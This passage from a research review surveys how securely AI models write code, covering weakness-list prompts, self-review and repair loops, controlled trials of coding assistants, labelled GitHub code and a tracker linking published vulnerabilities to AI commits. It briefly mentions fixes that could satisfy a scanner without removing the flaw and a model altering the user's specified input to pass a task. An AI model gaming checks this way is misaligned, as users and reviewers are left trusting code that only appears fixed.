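Strong and weak models responded differently, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3.6-27B, the general request raised the share of tasks with a working and secure program from 71% to 87%, and the list of weaknesses added only two more points. For the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, the general request made no difference, while the list raised the share from 30% to 43%. A general reminder about security was mostly enough for the stronger model, but the weaker one had to be told what to look for. The lists for all six models came from a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. When Gemma 3 4B made its own lists, its first three guesses included the expected weakness in only 9% of tasks, compared with 58% for Gemma 4 31B.

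Xu and colleagues also tested whether any mention of security would have the same effect. They gave four small and medium-sized models risky coding requests from a collection called CyberNative, and a language model trained for the purpose judged whether each program was safe. With a general request, 34% of the programs were safe. This rose to 44% when the prompt included weaknesses picked at random from the catalogue, and to 91% when it included relevant ones. When the prompt gave only the names and numbers of the relevant weaknesses, without descriptions or remedies, 88% of the programs were safe.

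That is good evidence that a model needs something to point it to the weakness. The name of a weakness includes little information about how to fix it, so the models must have supplied most of the method themselves. But naming the weakness does not always work better than a general instruction. In the tests by Bruni and colleagues, a description of the expected weakness cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of vulnerable programs by 28%, while the sentence about a security-aware developer cut it by 47%.

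In August 2026 Xu and colleagues tried the same collection on six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with optional reasoning switched off. On average, 22% of the programs were safe when the prompt contained only the task, 84% with a general request and 95% with the list of weaknesses. The 22% figure is low partly because some tasks require something dangerous. One task is to write a C++ program that uses `strcpy`, which does not check for space, to copy a long text into a ten-character buffer.

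This test did not check whether the programs worked. In the researchers' example of a safe solution to the `strcpy` task, the model shortened the text the user had specified. The judge's labels also matched human labels for only 84% of 142 generated Python programs.

The list of weaknesses reduced the share of working code by about two percentage points on CWEval and by somewhat more on BaxBench's web applications. On BaxBench, the share of Gemma 4 31B's applications that worked fell from 66% to 62% with the list, but the share that were both working and secure rose from 34% to 42%.

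### Asking for a repair

Khoury and colleagues suggested running an automated analysis on ChatGPT's code and giving it the results. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, tried this with GPT-3.5 on the 54 scenarios from the main part of the Copilot study. They took up to five vulnerable programs from each scenario, 160 in all. For each program, they gave ChatGPT the code, the weakness's ID number and CodeQL's message if that tool had found the weakness. If the new version still had the weakness, they told ChatGPT so, for up to five rounds.

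ChatGPT fixed 143 of the 160 programs (89%), about twice the rate of correction in the 2023 experiment. It had more attempts and more precise feedback, but the check was also easier to pass. In most scenarios CodeQL both provided the feedback and checked the result, so a change that satisfied the scanner without removing the flaw would count as a fix. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether these programs still worked.

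The failures were concentrated in a few scenarios. ChatGPT easily added a missing check that memory allocation had succeeded. But in all five attempts at a function that calculates the value of a share sale, it failed to check for a negative quantity. It also failed all five times to stop a web application from showing database errors to visitors. The two fixes it missed depend on what the program is for, which a standard warning does not fully describe.

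A model can also review its own code. Bruni and colleagues asked each model to look for security problems in its code and then improve the code using that review. One round reduced the share of programs with the expected weakness by 25% for GPT-3.5, 50% for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for GPT-4o. It also removed many other problems, and the average number of scanner findings of any type in GPT-4o-mini's programs fell from 1.27 to 0.38. The sentence about a security-aware developer had only reduced that average to 1.11.

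But self-review broke more working code than a better opening sentence in the prompt did. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, one round of review lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate on a single attempt from 87% to 77%, while the opening sentence left it unchanged.

Large reductions can also come from one simple change. When Tony and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own code, the weaknesses Bandit found fell from 113 to 38. Of the 75 that disappeared, 51 came from running web applications in a debugging mode meant for development. Findings about operating-system commands, a harder problem, stayed at 20.

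Xu and colleagues found self-review less effective than listing the likely weaknesses before coding. On CyberNative, self-review raised the share of safe programs from 18% to 55%, while the lists raised it to 91%. The models reviewed their own drafts, but the larger Gemma 4 31B wrote the lists, so the result does not prove that advice works better before coding than after. A stronger reviewer might have closed much of the gap.

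More rounds of revision do not necessarily help. For GPT-4o-mini, Bruni and colleagues found no further reduction in the expected weakness after the second round, and findings of all types rose from 0.38 to 0.42 per program between the first round and the third. That rise is too small to prove much, but other studies found clearer harm. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), models revised code ten times. They often fixed obvious flaws while adding new ones, even when the prompt asked for better security, and later rounds introduced flaws at a higher rate than early ones. More complex programs also tended to have more flaws. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a degradation rate of 28.6% for GPT-4o when it was explicitly told to strengthen security. In such revisions, the model may remove an input check while improving something else.

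Feedback is therefore most useful when it identifies a particular flaw, as CodeQL's messages did. A general request to improve security helps mostly in the first round or two, and someone still has to test that the program works and has no new flaws.

Models have become better at fixing flaws since 2023. In October 2024, Belozerov and colleagues gave GPT-4o code with 32 confirmed flaws, and it fixed 17. In September 2025, they repeated the test with newer models and a larger set of 56 flaws. GPT-4.1 fixed 42 (75%), Claude Opus 4.1 fixed 43 and GPT-5 fixed 44 (79%). The newer models did about as well on the 28 flaws that came from the original collection, so the larger set does not explain the improvement. Static analysis tools had already found all of these flaws, so the test cannot show how well the models find flaws that scanners miss. The score also doesn't count false alarms like those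 about the one-line program.

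## Programmers who use assistants, and generated code in real projects

Prompted tests measure how often a model writes vulnerable code, but they don't compare it with what people would write for the same tasks. The 40% vulnerability rate that Pearce and colleagues measured for Copilot could be higher or lower than the rate for programmers working without it. The tests also leave out the programmer using the assistant, who may correct a suggestion, reject it, or accept it without reading it.

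### Comparisons with human code

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* by Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested Copilot at 153 places in C and C++ projects where someone had written a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them in the file, then let Copilot continue from there. It repeated the flaw in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the eventual fix in 39 (25%). In the other 63 it wrote something else, and the researchers did not check whether that was secure.

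Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. But they tested it only on 153 cases where a person had written vulnerable code, so Copilot could not do worse than the humans. Another programmer given the same files would probably avoid many of those mistakes. The experiment is more informative about which mistakes Copilot shares with people. When the flaw was a missing check on input, Copilot never wrote the fix. With null pointer errors, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, it wrote the fix more often than the flaw.

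In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that programmers already copied code from. They gave GPT-3.5 security-related Java questions from the site and scanned 108 pairs of snippets with CodeQL. The scanner found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's snippets and 302 in Stack Overflow's, but roughly four in five snippets from each source had at least one (87 from ChatGPT and 83 from Stack Overflow).

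Weak cryptography accounts for half of the difference between the 248 problems found in ChatGPT's code and the 302 found in the human answers. The human answers were written for questions from 2008 to 2017, so some may be out of date. ChatGPT did worse on hard-coded credentials, with 36 cases against 20. The scan also covered code quality, so the totals include problems such as comparisons that always give the same result. The comparison is useful for choosing where to copy code from, but it doesn't cover the code that programmers write themselves.

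*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) reports that Chong and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o. They used static analysis to compare its C programs with human solutions to the same problems. GPT-4o's code had 11.2% more security issues in exercises from the practice site LeetCode, and 7.1% more in implementations of algorithms.

### Two trials that seem to disagree

Researchers have randomly assigned people to program with or without an assistant to test how it affects the security of their code. Two early trials used assistants built on OpenAI's Codex and reached different conclusions.

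Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave an assistant to 33 people and had another 14 work without one. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. They had up to two hours for a set of short tasks, and everybody could search the web. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague. These are the shares of participants who wrote a fully secure solution to each of the others:

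| Task | Language | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL table | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text | C | 21% | 14% |

In the SQL task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant submitted code open to SQL injection, compared with 1 of the 14 without it. The assistant often wrote code that put user input directly into the query, and participants copied it.

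The control group had only 14 people, so each person changes a percentage by about seven points. Perry and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a regression that controlled for programming experience, student status and security training. The coefficient for access to the assistant is −0.63, so access cut the odds of a secure solution by about 47%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase (p = 0.056). In the abstract, they describe the assisted code as "significantly less secure". The difference is statistically significant in several individual comparisons, but the combined result narrowly misses the 5% threshold.

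On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Within the assisted group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people with secure answers did, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the folder task. One participant received message-signing code that lacked an import statement, added the missing library, tested that the program worked, and submitted it, but the code was insecure. 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested.

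In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found little difference in security between code written with and without an assistant. They gave 58 students, half of whom had an assistant, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. The program stores the list as a chain of items, each holding the memory address of the next, which makes memory errors easy to make. Three of the researchers then read the code together, without knowing which group had written it, and counted severe flaws, meaning those on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

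The researchers asked whether the assisted group had over 10% more severe flaws per line than the control group, a margin they took from medical trials. They could rule that out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for those that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06). Measured per function instead of per line, the assisted group did slightly worse than the control group, with 2.21 severe flaws in each compiling function against 2.09. The assisted group also finished more of the work, producing 204 compiling functions to the control group's 139, and therefore had more severe flaws in total, 451 against 290.

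Sandoval and colleagues also traced the flaws in the assisted group's code to their source. The students had typed 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws. The rest came from the assistant's suggestions, some of which the students had edited. Code from the two sources had about the same number of flaws per line.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, security often depended on one decision, such as which library to use or how to build a query, and Codex's code tended to use the convenient option. The shopping list task required many small checks, which the students omitted roughly as often as Codex did. The C task in the trial by Perry and colleagues also showed no clear difference, which supports this explanation.

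Differences between the participants explain less, because both trials recruited mainly students, but those in the C trial had two weeks and ready-made tests, which gave them more opportunity to correct bad suggestions. The strength of the model does not explain the difference in results, since the assistant that did more harm used the more powerful version of Codex. The results are also closer than they first appear, because one trial could not quite rule out that the assistant made no difference, and the other could not rule out a small increase in flaws.

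### Trials with newer tools

More recent trials have mostly found no overall effect on security. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired freelance developers through the website Upwork to build, in Python, part of a web application that lets people register, log in and manage a list of links. The developers used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. The researchers gave each of the 159 submissions up to five points for avoiding four common weaknesses and storing passwords safely.

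The three groups did not differ significantly, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Jost and colleagues chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a small one.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied 44 professional developers, each of whom did one Java task with Copilot and another without. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. A common mistake in the first task is to accept any certificate (the file that proves a server's identity), which lets an attacker pose as the server and read the traffic. Copilot, running on GPT-4o, helped the developers write working code and slightly reduced some insecure patterns, but did not significantly improve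 security overall.

The developers knew that the researchers would judge the security of their code, yet only two of the 44 considered security in their prompts. Many also didn't notice that their finished code was insecure. In the earlier trial by Perry and colleagues, only 1% of prompts mentioned security or safety. Many professionals, like the novice whom Khoury and colleagues imitated, leave security out of their prompts. When Mousavi and colleagues later tried prompts that targeted security, Copilot avoided some of the mistakes but not all.

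Assistants may also help more with harder problems. Jost and colleagues describe a trial by Asare and colleagues in which 25 students and professionals worked on two problems in C. Those with Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the more complex problem, but Copilot had no effect on the security of solutions to the easier one.

These trials tested assistants that answer a developer's requests or complete code in the editor. The results may not apply to coding agents, because they leave the developer with much more code to review.

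### Labelled code on GitHub

Participants in a trial know they are being observed, and nobody will use their code. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, instead looked for generated code that people had published. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot", read the results, and removed solutions to programming exercises. This left 733 Python and JavaScript files in the final version of the study (2025), 672 of them from Copilot.

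The researchers scanned each file with CodeQL and a second tool for its language, then removed false alarms by hand. They found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files. Both rates were lower than the rate in the 2021 Copilot test, even though the researchers counted every type of weakness. But the GitHub files included games and everyday utilities as well as riskier tasks, so the lower rates do not show that developers had corrected Copilot's mistakes.

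Fu and colleagues also asked Copilot Chat, the chatbot version, to repair the flaws. It fixed 19.3% with its standard repair command and up to 55.5% when the researchers included the scanner's warning. This agrees with the experiments in which models made better repairs after someone pointed out the specific flaw.

The sample includes only code that developers had labelled as AI-generated. Most of the projects were small and had few followers, and people who announce that Copilot wrote a file may differ from those who don't. More than half of the files came from projects whose descriptions credited an AI tool with all the code, a claim the researchers accepted without checking. They also didn't compare the files with human code from similar projects. A larger search, described in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), returned 82,413 files in February 2024, but it too could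 find only labelled code.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities

Another approach is to start with a known vulnerability and trace it back to whoever wrote the code. The Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at Georgia Tech does this in its *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list that covers vulnerabilities published since May 2025. The name comes from "vibe coding", a term for programming mostly by giving instructions to an AI.

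The method relies on commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history. Each commit includes a name and a message, and some AI tools add themselves as co-author. According to the Vibe Security Radar site, the software takes a published vulnerability, finds the commit that fixed it, and uses the project's history to identify the earlier commits that introduced the faulty lines. It searches those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools. If it finds one, it uses a language model to assess whether that commit caused the vulnerability.

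By 24 March 2026 the lab had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools and rated 43 of them high or critical. One was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can reach through the chat service Feishu. It was supposed to accept messages only from permitted accounts, but it also compared the sender's display name with the list of permitted IDs, so anybody could get in by changing their display name to one of those IDs.

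The count rose from 6 vulnerabilities in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. But the count does not measure how risky AI-written code is. The 78 cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories the lab had scanned, and the lab's method works only on advisories that include a fix, which 24% did. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the lab's researchers, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and not a ratio. Zhao said the remaining vulnerabilities were not necessarily written by humans. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but most of the signatures were gone, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases.

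A co-author line also does not prove that the AI wrote the faulty part, because a developer may edit generated code before saving it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI's role in fixing published vulnerabilities, adds that anyone can put any name on a commit and that a tool may share its name with a person. The signatures do not allow a fair comparison between tools either. Eight of ten recent entries on the Radar in March named the coding agent Claude Code, which could reflect how many people use it or how consistently it adds its signature.

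The number of published vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them. As Livshits points out, AI tools increasingly find unknown flaws even in programs that experts have tested heavily. The same should happen with generated code. If such a tool finds a mistake that a person made ten years ago, the mistake is recorded as a new vulnerability. The rise on the Radar between January and March could therefore come from more AI-written code, less secure code, better detection, or some mixture. Separating these causes would require knowing how much of the code in the affected projects came from AI, which unsigned commits also hide.
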